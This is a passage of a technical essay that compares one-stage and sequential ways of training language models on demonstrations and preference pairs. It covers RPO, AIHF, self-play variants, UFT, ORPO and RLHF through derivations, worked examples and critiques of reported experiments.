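The derivations also give different weights. In the RPO theorem, η and β both shrink in proportion to 1/√N for N preference pairs, so the SFT weight ηβ shrinks as 1/N. In the likelihood, with one imitated response per pair, the weight would stay at 1 for any N. Liu and colleagues selected η = 0.005 by validation, which makes the weight 0.005β. Li and colleagues tried similarly small values of w₁. Such small weights are easier to explain if the SFT term is a mild safeguard than if it counts each imitated response as evidence, although tuning for performance does not show why a weight works.

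The pessimism argument also has weaknesses. Its theorem bounds how far the policy's expected true reward can fall below that of any policy the data covers well. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, but it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall until there are about 22 million pairs, even with the most favourable coverage. The argument also swaps a maximum and a minimum, which is justified for convex sets of rewards, such as linear models, but the functions that a neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set.

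The derivation gives a reason to expect the SFT term to help even if demonstrators and raters share no reward. DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair as long as the gap between them grows, and Liu and colleagues found that preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO. Good performance alone therefore doesn't justify treating the loss as evidence about a shared reward. That would take further support, such as an implicit reward learned from demonstrations that predicts unseen preference labels.

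### Demonstrations against the model's own samples

Li and colleagues give a third version, Self-Play AIHF, which keeps the DPO term but replaces log π(y|x) for each demonstration with

log σ( β log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) − β log( π(ỹ|x)/π0(ỹ|x) ) ),

where ỹ is a response sampled from the policy. This is the DPO objective for a synthetic pair in which the demonstration always wins. It follows SPIN, the self-play method for demonstrations alone. SPIN also replaces the reference model in each round with the model from the previous round.

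The log-sigmoid distinguishes this term from the demonstration likelihood. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that replacing the log-sigmoid with the plain difference gives SPIN the same expected gradient as SFT, provided the samples come from the current policy.

With the log-sigmoid, the answer depends on β. With unlimited demonstrations, an unrestricted policy, and losing responses sampled from π0, the best-fitting score is again log( πE(y|x)/π0(y|x) ), where πE is the demonstrators' distribution. Setting β log( π/π0 ) equal to this score, up to a constant, gives a policy proportional to

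π0(y|x) · ( πE(y|x)/π0(y|x) )^(1/β).

At β = 1 this is πE, which SFT also finds. If the demonstrators write C 53 per cent of the time, SFT reproduces that figure at every β. The self-play term raises this to 80 per cent at β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9 per cent at β = 0.1. The small β values common in DPO would greatly exaggerate the demonstrators' preferences if training reached the optimum.

The result changes again if the losing responses always come from the current policy. With π0 fixed, training settles between the reference model and the demonstrators, as it does for the log-sigmoid version of demonstration-only IRL. At β = 0.1, C ends at 50 per cent. In SPIN, where the reference model changes too, the demonstrators' distribution is a stable point only if β is above one half, because solving each round exactly multiplies the error in every log-probability ratio by 1 − 1/β. At β = 0.1,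 the error would change sign and grow ninefold each round, but real runs stop well short of an exact solution.

The log-sigmoid in the self-play term makes a demonstration count roughly as much as a preference label, so long demonstrations no longer outweigh the labels. This is a reasonable way to balance the two datasets, but it assumes that a rater would compare the demonstration with the model's own answer and tend to prefer the demonstration. The term doesn't model how often a demonstrator would write each answer, which is the information the demonstration likelihood uses.

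### Top scores, odds ratios and the missing KL term

Other one-stage losses also combine imitation with preferences. *UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) converts demonstrations into scored responses. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO; Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. The table omits the prompt and lists the quantity each method maximizes for an imitated response y.

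| Method | Term for the imitated response y | Assumption about y |
|---|---|---|
| Direct AIHF | log π(y) | A draw from the soft-optimal policy |
| RPO | log π(y) | A response the preference data covers well |
| Self-Play AIHF | log σ( β log(π(y)/π0(y)) − β log(π(ỹ)/π0(ỹ)) ) | It tends to beat the model's sample ỹ |
| UFT | −( 1 − σ( β log(π(y)/π0(y)) ) )² | It deserves the highest score |
| ORPO | log p(y), the average log-probability per token | It is the preferred response in a pair |

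UFT defines the reward as β log( π(y|x)/π0(y|x) ), without the term β log Z(x), and trains it to match a given score. Demonstrations get the maximum score, 1. Dropping β log Z(x) doesn't change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, but it fixes the absolute level of the reward, which UFT trains on. Because probabilities must sum to one, a language model can't make every response to a prompt more likely than it is under the reference model, so it can't give every response a reward of 1, even if they all deserve it.

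Wang and colleagues argue, in what they call a heuristic proof, that UFT can replace SFT because both raise the probability of the demonstrated response. But the two losses have different optima. In the running example with β = 1 and unlimited demonstrations, minimizing the UFT loss gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40, while the demonstrators' frequencies are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The squared error flattens once a response is well above its reference probability, so common demonstrations have less influence than in SFT.

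The difference between UFT and SFT shrinks as β decreases. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.01, at which the UFT loss starts out as a scaled-down version of the SFT loss. The weight on a demonstration's gradient falls to about 42 per cent of its initial value once the demonstration's log-probability has risen by 100, or half a unit per token for a 200-token response. They credit UFT's advantage over SFT to a KL term that keeps the model close to the pretrained one, but the loss contains no separate KL penalty, only this decreasing weight.

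Trained with UFT on 20,000 UltraChat examples and no preference data, a Mistral 7B model averaged 30.09 per cent on one set of benchmarks and 64.25 per cent on another, compared with 29.87 and 63.17 per cent for SFT. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, UFT scored lower than SFT on one set (48.71 against 48.88) and higher on the other (78.19 against 77.91). These differences are small, and the methods used different learning rates.

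ORPO's preference term is

log σ( log[ p(y⁺)/(1 − p(y⁺)) ] − log[ p(y⁻)/(1 − p(y⁻)) ] ),

where p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It has the Bradley–Terry form, with the log-odds of p as the reward. But no fixed reference model makes π the soft-optimal policy for that reward, so the imitation and preference terms do not share a reward in the sense of AIHF. If each response in the running example were a single token, the soft-optimal policy would imply a probability of 0.84 that C beats A, which matches neither the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards nor the restricted-choice formula. Like RPO in its experiments, ORPO imitates the preferred responses and so uses the same choice as two kinds of evidence.

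*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* concerns SFT followed by DPO, not a joint loss, but it claims to find a flaw in the SFT term that all these comparisons take as a baseline. It starts from the problem of minimizing

D(π, πE) + β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where D is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of the gap between two distributions. An equivalent problem chooses a reward r to minimize

[ average of f*(−r) over demonstrations ] + max over π of [ expected r − β · KL(π ‖ π0) ],

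where f* is a function determined by the choice of D. The paper picks total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and takes f* to be the identity. Substituting the implicit reward then leaves β log π(y|x) and some terms that don't depend on the policy. The reference model survives only in such a constant, so the KL penalty has no effect on the gradient.

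The proposed remedies are to lower the learning rate for SFT and to use other divergences that keep the penalty active. The smaller learning rate raised the win rate after DPO from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent in the best case. This is useful in practice, though one would expect from many accounts of fine-tuning that smaller steps preserve more of the original model.

The derivation shows, however, that SFT is a special case of implicit reward learning because the reward is unrestricted, as in the earlier equivalence, and that total variation plays no real part. For total variation, f* is the identity only between −½ and ½, so the reward has to stay within those limits. Without them, the best reward puts an infinite penalty on any mismatch with the demonstrators, which the KL penalty cannot offset. In the running example at β = 1, the original problem with the limits gives C a probability of 0.37,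 between the reference model's 0.20 and the demonstrators' 0.53. Removing the limits gives 0.53, which is the SFT solution.

### Why equivalent forms give different models

In Li and colleagues' experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, AIHF scored higher with an explicit reward model than in its direct form. If both forms optimize the same likelihood, some condition for their equivalence must fail. Swamy and colleagues study this kind of gap for preference pairs alone. They prove that when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, fitting a reward and then exactly optimizing it gives the same policy as DPO. This holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, as long as the policy class contains the best policies. The reward model learns only from the labels, and text sampled from the policy adds no human judgement, so fitting a reward first cannot add information.

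They then compared offline and online DPO on summarization, using Pythia models with the same starting checkpoint, preference data and hyperparameters. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, an explicit reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Online DPO did clearly better, and it improved even a model that had already been through offline DPO. When they varied the amount of data, the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that online DPO does better because extra samples make the optimization easier.

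Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. An explicit reward model scores only the finished text, whereas a language model has to encode how good all the possible continuations are in the probability of each token. Its token scores therefore resemble long-run values more than rewards. Converting a reward into these values requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, even though the two are equivalent in theory. If simple functions take less data to learn, learning a simple reward first limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

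If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Online DPO improved win rates by at most about one percentage point on two-word summaries, which need little planning. It gave no improvement when the score was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can't compute without knowing that summary. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. These are good tests, but they all involve summarization.

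In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the chance of generating a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = β = 1, a model that initially answers correctly once in a billion attempts could learn to rank all the answers this way and still answer correctly less than three times in a billion.

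They also trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward classified 99.3 per cent of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for an explicit reward, yet the model could not generate any correct cycles. A language model can therefore learn to judge answers through its probabilities without learning to write good ones. But the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and the experiment doesn't explain why explicit rewards led to better summaries.

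Razin and colleagues instead argue that implicit rewards are weak because they depend on exact wording. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole response. Training it to prefer "I apologize for the delay" also raises the score of "Sorry this is late" if the two have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, and raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another that would fit in the same place.

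In a controlled test, explicit and implicit rewards both learned perfectly to prefer agreement to disagreement. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward still scored 100 per cent. The implicit reward scored about 2 per cent because it had learned the wording, and it ranked almost every paraphrased pair the wrong way round. With larger chat datasets and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, explicit rewards did better on paraphrased and translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

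Dependence on wording is a plausible reason to prefer an explicit reward for joint learning. A demonstration gives only one phrasing of a good answer, and the SFT term raises the probability of exactly those tokens. A reward model could in principle score paraphrases similarly, and reinforcement learning could then train the policy on those scores. But both studies trained their rewards on preference pairs, so extending this benefit to demonstrations is an extrapolation. The comparison by Li and colleagues can't isolate the benefit either, because only the explicit form trains on fresh samples.

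## The statistical argument against estimating in sequence

The main theoretical case for joint estimation does not depend on whether the reward is explicit or implicit. Li and colleagues make it for a single prompt with a finite set of responses, where one can write down the policy that each method would reach with perfect optimization. They argue that the sequential pipeline goes wrong when one dataset is much smaller than the other. Zeng and colleagues repeat the claim in their tutorial and cite this analysis as support. It rests on five premises:

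1. Every response has its own reward, so data about one response reveals nothing about the quality of another.
2. Demonstrators and raters follow the same reward. The reference model is uniform and β = 1, so a demonstrator writes y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), and a rater choosing between two responses picks them in the same proportions.
3. The joint method counts every demonstration and every label once, which sets the weight w₁ to the ratio of the dataset sizes.
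4. The sequential pipeline runs SFT to its optimum, uses the result as the reference model, and then exactly optimizes a reward fitted to the preference pairs alone.
5. The ideal policy writes each response as often as the demonstrators would if there were unlimited data.

Unless the text names Li and colleagues or another source, the calculations below do not appear in their papers.

### Multiplying estimates and pooling counts

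Suppose there are N_D demonstrations, of which d(y) contain the response y. SFT gives y its observed frequency, π_D(y) = d(y)/N_D. This is the softmax of a reward r_D(y) = log π_D(y). The preference pairs lead to a second, separate estimate r_P(y). Reinforcement learning with π_D as the reference model then produces

π_seq(y) ∝ π_D(y) · exp(r_P(y)) = exp( r_D(y) + r_P(y) ).

The sequential policy is therefore the softmax of the sum of two separately estimated rewards, as Li and colleagues point out.

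The joint method estimates one reward. Let v(y) be the number of comparisons that y won and n(y,y′) the number of comparisons between y and y′. Setting the gradient of the joint log-likelihood to zero gives, for every y,

d(y) + v(y) = N_D · π(y) + Σ n(y,y′) · π(y) / ( π(y) + π(y′) ),

with the sum over all other responses y′. The left side is the number of times that somebody wrote y or preferred it, and the right side is the number that the fitted policy predicts. If there are only two responses, π(y₁) + π(y₂) = 1 and the equation reduces to

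π_joint(y₁) = ( d(y₁) + v(y₁) ) / ( N_D + N_P ),

where N_P is the number of comparisons. The joint method simply pools the counts.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the two responses are equally good, so the ideal policy produces each half the time. The 100 demonstrations split evenly, but y₁ happens to win six of the ten comparisons. The joint policy gives y₁ a probability of 56/110, or 0.509. The sequential policy multiplies 0.5 by 0.6 for y₁ and 0.5 by 0.4 for y₂, which gives y₁ a probability of 0.6 after normalizing. The second row of the table reverses the proportions, with few demonstrations and many comparisons, and the last two rows give further examples.

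| Demonstrations of y₁ | Comparisons won by y₁ | Joint policy, y₁ | Sequential policy, y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.509 | 0.600 |
| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 0.509 | 0.600 |
| 50 of 100 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| 80 of 100 | 2 of 10 | 0.745 | 0.500 |

The sequential policy is the same in the first and third rows, although the third row has a thousand times as many comparisons. In the last row, ten comparisons cancel the effect of a hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning takes π_D and r_P as inputs but not the amount of data used to estimate each, so it treats them as equally reliable.

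Estimating in sequence can be perfectly efficient if each stage also passes on the uncertainty of its estimate. The order of the datasets doesn't matter, because multiplying their likelihoods gives the same result either way. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, updates on the 100 demonstrations and then updates on the ten labels would find 56/110 the most probable value. DemPref, the robotics method that refines a belief from demonstrations with each new comparison, works in roughly this way. RLHF differs because it passes on only a single estimate from SFT, then adds a second without reducing its weight to account for uncertainty.

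The example also favors the sequential pipeline, because the true reward difference is zero and adding two correct estimates of it still gives zero. The error of 0.1 comes entirely from noise in the ten comparisons. If one response were better than the other, the two policies would differ even with unlimited data.

### Noise in the two policies

Li and colleagues also argue that the joint policy has lower variance, but they compare it with policies fitted to only one of the datasets and not with RLHF. The comparison with RLHF is easy to make for two responses. The log-odds of y₁ are log( π(y₁)/π(y₂) ), which equals the reward difference when the reference is uniform. If N independent observations each favour y₁ with probability p, the estimated log-odds have a variance of about

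1 / ( N · p · (1 − p) ),

which is 4/N when p is one half. That is 0.04 for 100 demonstrations and 0.4 for ten comparisons. The sequential policy adds the two estimates, so their variances add up to 0.44. The joint policy has 110 observations and a variance of 4/110, or about 0.036.

Expressed as probabilities, the typical error is about 17 percentage points for the sequential policy and about 5 for the joint one. Using the demonstrations alone would also give an error of about 5 points, so the joint method gains little here from the ten comparisons, as one should expect from so few. Its advantage over the sequential method is that the comparisons add little error.

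In general, the sequential variance exceeds the joint variance by a factor of

2 + N_D/N_P + N_P/N_D.

This factor is 12.1 in the example and grows as the datasets become more unbalanced. That growth is consistent with the claim in Li and colleagues' conference abstract that their method's advantage was greatest with unbalanced data, although experiments with neural networks could show the same pattern for other reasons.

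When the datasets are the same size, the sequential log-odds have four times the variance of the joint ones, but this overstates the problem. The sequential log-odds are the sum of two estimates of the same quantity, so on average they are about twice the true value. Halving them to put both methods on the same scale divides their variance by four, which removes the whole difference. Even without halving, the two policies always favour the same response, because y₁ has the larger product of probabilities exactly when it has the larger total count, though the sequential policy gives the favoured response a higher probability.

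When the datasets differ in size, the sequential pipeline is also less accurate about which response is better. Suppose demonstrators and raters both choose y₁ with probability 0.6. With 100 demonstrations and ten comparisons, the joint policy favours the worse response, y₂, about 2 per cent of the time and the sequential policy about 11 per cent.

A developer could correct this without joint training. The temperature β in the third stage divides the fitted reward, so β = 10 gives the ten comparisons a tenth of the demonstrations' weight. Raising the resulting probabilities to the power 1/1.1 and renormalizing restores the scale. In the example, this gives 0.509, which matches the joint policy to three decimal places, with the same approximate variance of 0.036. In practice, developers don't choose β by counting data, and they often choose values far below one. With β = 0.1 and a reward fitted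 without a factor of 1/β, six wins out of ten would give y₁ a probability of 0.98.

This version of the argument is no reason to prefer an explicit reward model either. When every response has its own reward, minimising the sum of an SFT loss and a DPO loss leads to the same pooled counts. Swamy and colleagues have a similar result for preference pairs, in which fitting a reward model first leaves the final policy unchanged.

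### The weighted-average claim

Li and colleagues describe the joint policy as a weighted average of the two single-source policies. For two responses this is exact:

π_joint(y₁) = [ N_D/(N_D + N_P) ] · π_D(y₁) + [ N_P/(N_D + N_P) ] · π_P(y₁),

where π_P is the softmax of the reward fitted to preferences alone. In the first example the weights are 10/11 and 1/11.

With more responses, the derivation needs a factor that depends on a policy,

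ρ(y; π) = Σ n(y,y′) / ( π(y) + π(y′) ),

again summed over the other responses. The preference-only policy satisfies π_P(y) = v(y)/ρ(y; π_P). Substituting this and the SFT frequencies into the condition for the joint policy gives

π_joint(y) = [ N_D · π_D(y) + ρ(y; π_P) · π_P(y) ] / [ N_D + ρ(y; π_joint) ].

The numerator contains ρ at the preference-only policy, and the denominator contains ρ at the joint policy. Li and colleagues use the joint policy for both when they rewrite the expression as a weighted average, which is valid only if the two values of ρ are equal. The values are equal when there are two responses, because the probabilities in the denominator of ρ then always sum to one, but they generally differ when there are three or more.

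The difference can be large enough to matter. The student's three possible replies are the brush-off (A), the bare apology (B), and the apology with a reason and a new date (C). Suppose that A and B each appear nine times in 90 demonstrations and C appears 72 times, and that raters compare each pair 90 times. B beats both A and C by 80 to 10, while A and C tie at 45 wins each.

| Policy | A | B | C |
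|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Preferences only | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Joint | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Sequential | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Each dataset alone gives the brush-off a probability of 0.10, so any weighted average of the two would also give 0.10, but the joint policy gives it 0.16. The demonstrations raise C's reward, and because A and C tied in their comparisons, the fit raises A's reward too. The change is accounted for by the fall in ρ for A, from 550 at the preference-only policy to about 319 at the joint policy.

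The two datasets in this example conflict by design. If both reflect one reward, the two single-source policies approach the same distribution as data accumulates. The two values of ρ then approach each other, and the weighted average becomes a good approximation, though its weights may differ from one response to the next. When the single-source policies disagree, however, the joint policy need not lie between them. The variance argument doesn't depend on the formula. Standard likelihood theory implies that, if the model is right, using both datasets gives a large-sample variance no higher than using either alone.

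### Responses that the demonstrations miss

A larger example in the AIHF paper has 50 possible responses, 2,000 demonstrations and 200 comparisons for every pair of responses. Some responses never appear in the demonstrations, so SFT gives them zero probability. The sequential policy multiplies this probability by an exponentiated reward, which leaves it at zero, so the policy can never produce those responses. The joint policy can produce them because winning a comparison adds to a response's count just as a demonstration does.

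This example has far more comparisons than demonstrations. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, so there are 245,000 comparisons. If all the responses were equally likely, ρ would also be 245,000, and the demonstrations would have a weight of 2,000/247,000, or 0.8 per cent. The joint policy would be almost the same as one fitted to preferences alone. The example shows that a method should not let missing demonstrations outweigh plentiful comparisons, but it offers little evidence that combining the two datasets helps.

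How much the missing responses matter depends on why they are missing. If the demonstrations are fair draws from the ideal policy, the missing responses are almost certainly rare, and leaving them out does little harm. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 14 per cent chance of never appearing in 2,000 draws, while for one with a probability of 1 in 100 the chance is about two in a billion. The omissions do more harm if the people who built the dataset collected only certain kinds of answer. In that case, however, the demonstrations are not fair draws, and the joint likelihood wrongly counts the absence of a response as evidence that its reward is low. In the 50-response example, there are enough comparisons to outweigh that mistake.

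Language models do not assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small values have a similar effect. If SFT makes y₁ 999 times less likely than y₂, reinforcement learning with β = 1 needs a reward difference of 6.9 to make them equally likely. A rater with that reward difference would choose y₁ 99.9 per cent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". For pairs of responses generated from Llama-2-7B, Xiao, Li and colleagues found that the reference model's relative probability was often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest that differences in response length may be responsible.

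Joint training has the same problem if its reference model is uneven. A response with very low probability under π0 stays rare under AIHF too, unless its reward is very high. The coverage example avoids this by using a uniform reference model.

Another remedy is to collect comparisons between the SFT model's own responses, which can reduce the mismatch between the responses in the preference data and the KL reference policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* studies users whose preferences differ and asks how far their average utility under RLHF falls short of the best attainable average. Earlier work had found that the ratio of the best attainable average to the RLHF average could grow exponentially with the parameter that sets how strongly utility affects users' choices. The paper analyses RLHF with limits on the reward and attributes that growth to the mismatch. Xiao and colleagues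 describe the standard pipeline as comparing the SFT model's own responses, but the larger AIHF experiments use UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a variety of other models.

### Double counting and the purpose of the policy

Suppose that y₁ accounts for 70 per cent of the demonstrations and wins 70 per cent of the comparisons, with plenty of data in both cases. The joint policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.7. The sequential policy gives it

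0.7 · 0.7 / ( 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3 ) = 0.49/0.58 = 0.845.

Both datasets provide estimates of the same reward difference, log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, and the sequential pipeline adds the two estimates as if they were separate advantages of y₁. If the policy is supposed to match the demonstrators, this counts the same advantage twice, and collecting more data will not correct the error.

Xiao and colleagues derive the same product rule for any reference model and show that at β = 1 the trained policy's relative probabilities match the reward model's preferences only if the reference model is uniform. They regard the mismatch as a bias because the share of people who hold a preference can affect a decision. For example, a restaurant chain may choose differently between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish if 90 per cent of customers prefer the vegan one than if 20 per cent do, so a language model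 that exaggerates the majority's view would mislead the chain.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with one that only encourages variety. In theory, this makes the policy match the reward model, but it also removes the reference model's protection against gibberish. On the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, perplexity, a measure of how unnatural text is, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the new penalty only to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT.

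Matching the reward model avoids counting the demonstrations twice, but unlike pooling the data, it ignores them entirely. In the first example, with 100 evenly split demonstrations and six wins out of ten, a policy that matches the reward model gives y₁ a probability of 0.6, the same as the sequential pipeline.

A developer may also have good reason to want 0.845. Under the random-error account of the Bradley–Terry model, y₁ is better and raters choose y₂ 30 per cent of the time because they misjudge the rewards, so a policy that writes y₂ that often reproduces their mistakes. With the reward of y₂ set to zero, the expected reward is 0.59 when the probability of y₁ is 0.7, 0.72 when it is 0.845, and 0.85 when the policy always writes y₁. Zeng and colleagues themselves credit RLHF's advantage over SFT partly to its ability to find responses of higher quality than the demonstrations, and a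 developer with that aim wouldn't consider 0.7 ideal.

Whether 0.7 is right therefore depends on the cause of the disagreement in the data. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 37 per cent among annotators in one project and 23 per cent between annotators and researchers in another, even though the annotators were trained. Legitimate differences in taste would be a reason to preserve the proportions, but carelessness or difficulty in judging would not. One cannot identify the cause from the label frequencies alone.

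Aiming for higher reward weakens the objection to double counting but not the objection about unequal data. Someone who wants a sharper policy can fit the reward jointly, then optimize it with a smaller β. When both datasets show 0.7, halving β after the joint fit gives 0.845, the same as the sequential pipeline. When 100 demonstrations split evenly and ten comparisons split six to four, halving β gives only 0.518, because the estimated reward difference is tiny, while the sequential pipeline gives 0.6. Joint estimation lets a developer decide how strongly to act on a reward separately from how much to trust each dataset. That seems to me a better argument for it than matching the demonstrators.

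### A reference model that is not uniform

The analysis so far assumes a uniform reference model, but the language-model runs in the AIHF papers start from fine-tuned models. Using a fine-tuned reference model changes the joint policy even when the two datasets agree. Suppose π0 gives y₁ a probability of 0.7, as it would after successful SFT on demonstrations that contain y₁ 70 per cent of the time. Raters again prefer y₁ 70 per cent of the time and follow the Bradley–Terry model, so their choices depend only on the reward.

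Let s be the log-odds of y₁ under the policy. The reference model contributes log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to s, and the reward difference contributes the rest, s − 0.847. The demonstration term is highest when the policy probability σ(s) is 0.7, which makes the reward difference zero. The comparison term is highest when σ(s − 0.847) = 0.7, which makes the reward difference 0.847. Then s = 2 × 0.847, and the policy probability is 0.845.

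With equal amounts of data, the joint optimum is where the two gradients cancel:

[ 0.7 − σ(s) ] + [ 0.7 − σ(s − 0.847) ] = 0.

The solution is s ≈ 1.307, which gives y₁ a probability of about 0.787. The fitted reward difference is 0.46, so the model predicts that raters prefer y₁ only 61 per cent of the time. The joint policy no longer matches the demonstrators' choices, and the joint reward no longer matches the raters' preferences, although both groups chose y₁ equally often. More data in the same proportions would leave the probability at 0.787.

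The weight w₁ now determines how much of the double counting returns. At 3.4, the ratio of the dataset sizes in the larger AIHF experiments, the probability of y₁ is 0.743. At 0.01, the largest value that Li and colleagues tested for the direct form, it is 0.844, almost the same as the sequential policy's 0.845. Real demonstrations have many tokens and so a stronger effect than a single binary choice, so 0.844 shouldn't be taken as an estimate for an actual run. But the example shows that a joint objective can produce nearly the same policy as the pipeline it is meant to replace.

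If raters instead followed the restricted-choice formula, in which the reference model also affects their choices, both terms would be highest at 0.7 and the conflict would disappear. A more practical solution is to use the pretrained model as π0, so that the demonstrations still differ from the reference as the shared-reward assumption describes. With the running example's original probabilities and rewards, the joint policy then gives C its correct probability of 0.53. The sequential pipeline first learns 0.53 from the demonstrations and then applies the reward again, which raises C to 0.80. Training can still begin from an SFT checkpoint, because the starting weights and the reference model in the penalty are separate choices.

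### Demonstrators and raters with different standards

All these calculations assume that demonstrators and raters share a reward, and pooling can hide the fact that they don't. Suppose that 80 of 100 demonstrations contain y₁, but y₁ wins only 20 of 100 comparisons. The joint and sequential policies both give y₁ a probability of 0.5, which describes neither group. The joint estimate looks precise because its variance is calculated as if all 200 observations reflected one reward. Fitted separately, the two reward differences are +1.39 and −1.39, nearly eight standard errors apart, so a developer who compared them before pooling would see the conflict. Preferences may differ even within a single dataset, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, and adding demonstrations brings in another group of people or another model. In some experiments, Li and colleagues deliberately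 combine high-quality demonstrations with preference data of low or medium quality. Lower-quality preference data need not reflect lower standards, since a rater can correctly pick the better of two poor answers. But if the raters' standards are also lower, the two groups don't share a reward, and weighting every observation equally pulls the estimate toward the larger group's standards.

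## Experiments that compare joint training with SFT followed by RLHF

The calculations for a single prompt suggest that joint estimation should help most when one dataset is much larger than the other. Li and colleagues report that AIHF beat existing methods "by large margins" in experiments with language models and simulated robots, especially when the data were unbalanced. AIHF did score higher, but it usually differed from the baselines in other ways besides learning one reward from both demonstrations and preference pairs.

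### A small chat model

The most direct comparison with RLHF used Pythia-1B, an open model, and Anthropic-HH, a dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. All runs started from a model already trained with SFT. AIHF used 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs. A separate public reward model, beaver-7b, scored the trained models' responses.

Li and colleagues found that with 5,000 preference pairs, AIHF scored 1.167 on average and RLHF scored 0.710. The direct form, which trains only the language model, scored 0.752, the self-play form 0.640 and DPO 0.463. With 10,000 pairs, AIHF scored 1.190 and RLHF 0.896, while the direct and self-play forms both scored below RLHF. Doubling the number of pairs raised RLHF's score much more than AIHF's, but AIHF with 5,000 pairs still scored higher than RLHF with 10,000.

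These scores have no obvious unit. If beaver-7b's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.457 means a rater would prefer the higher-scoring response about 61 per cent of the time. The gap of 0.294 with 10,000 pairs corresponds to about 57 per cent.

The table arranges four of the scores by whether the demonstrations enter the loss after SFT and whether the method trains on new responses.

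| 5,000 preference pairs | Demonstrations not in the loss | Demonstrations in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on fixed data | DPO, 0.463 | Direct form, 0.752 |
| Explicit reward and new responses | RLHF, 0.710 | AIHF, 1.167 |

Adding the demonstrations raised the score by 0.289 on fixed data and by 0.457 with an explicit reward. The gain of 0.289 is the better evidence for the joint objective, because neither DPO nor the direct form has a reward model that could change during training. But the pessimism argument for RPO could also explain this gain, since it leads to the same loss and explains why the SFT term could help even if demonstrators and raters share no reward.

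Moving from DPO to RLHF raised the score by 0.247 without putting demonstrations in the loss. If this gain and the 0.289 gain added up, AIHF would score 0.999. The remaining 0.168 might come from AIHF continuing to update its reward as the policy changes, which the other three methods don't do.

AIHF's lead over RLHF was larger with half as many preference pairs as demonstrations (5,000 pairs) than with equal numbers (10,000 pairs). This agrees with the claim about unbalanced data, but a ratio of two to one is not very unbalanced. In the two-response calculation, the sequential method has 4.5 times the variance of the joint method at two to one and 4 times at one to one, so the predicted change is small. With equal numbers, the two methods favour the same response and differ only in how strongly, so unequal weighting can't explain AIHF's lead with 10,000 pairs. The lead may be larger with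 5,000 pairs simply because that is too few to train a good reward model.

### Winners of comparisons as demonstrations

Anthropic-HH contains no separate demonstrations. The 10,000 demonstrations that Li and colleagues used are the preferred responses from preference pairs, so each one already reflects a rater's choice. How this affects the comparison depends on where the demonstrations came from.

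If the 10,000 demonstrations were the winners of pairs outside the preference dataset, then with 5,000 preference pairs, AIHF's reward would learn from 15,000 human choices and the RLHF reward from only 5,000. A developer who had the 10,000 winners would normally have the losers too, and could train an ordinary reward model on all 15,000 pairs. RLHF gained 0.186 when the number of pairs doubled. If every doubling added the same amount, 15,000 pairs would bring it to about 1.0, still below AIHF's 1.167. This is only an extrapolation from two scores, but it suggests that the missing pairs might explain only part of AIHF's lead.

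If the demonstrations came from the same pairs as the labels, then in the run with 10,000 of each, AIHF would use each preferred response twice, once in its pair and once as a demonstration. It would have no human information that RLHF lacked, so any advantage would have to come from the training procedure.

In either case, winners of comparisons are not unbiased samples from the soft-optimal policy, as the RPO example showed. The demonstration likelihood treats them as if they were, so it underestimates how much better the good responses are. This is therefore a poor test of the shared-reward model, though it may be a reasonable test of AIHF as a training method.

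### Updating the reward without demonstrations

AIHF keeps updating its reward as the policy changes, while RLHF leaves its reward fixed. AIHF's benefit could therefore come from these updates instead of from the information about quality in the demonstrations.

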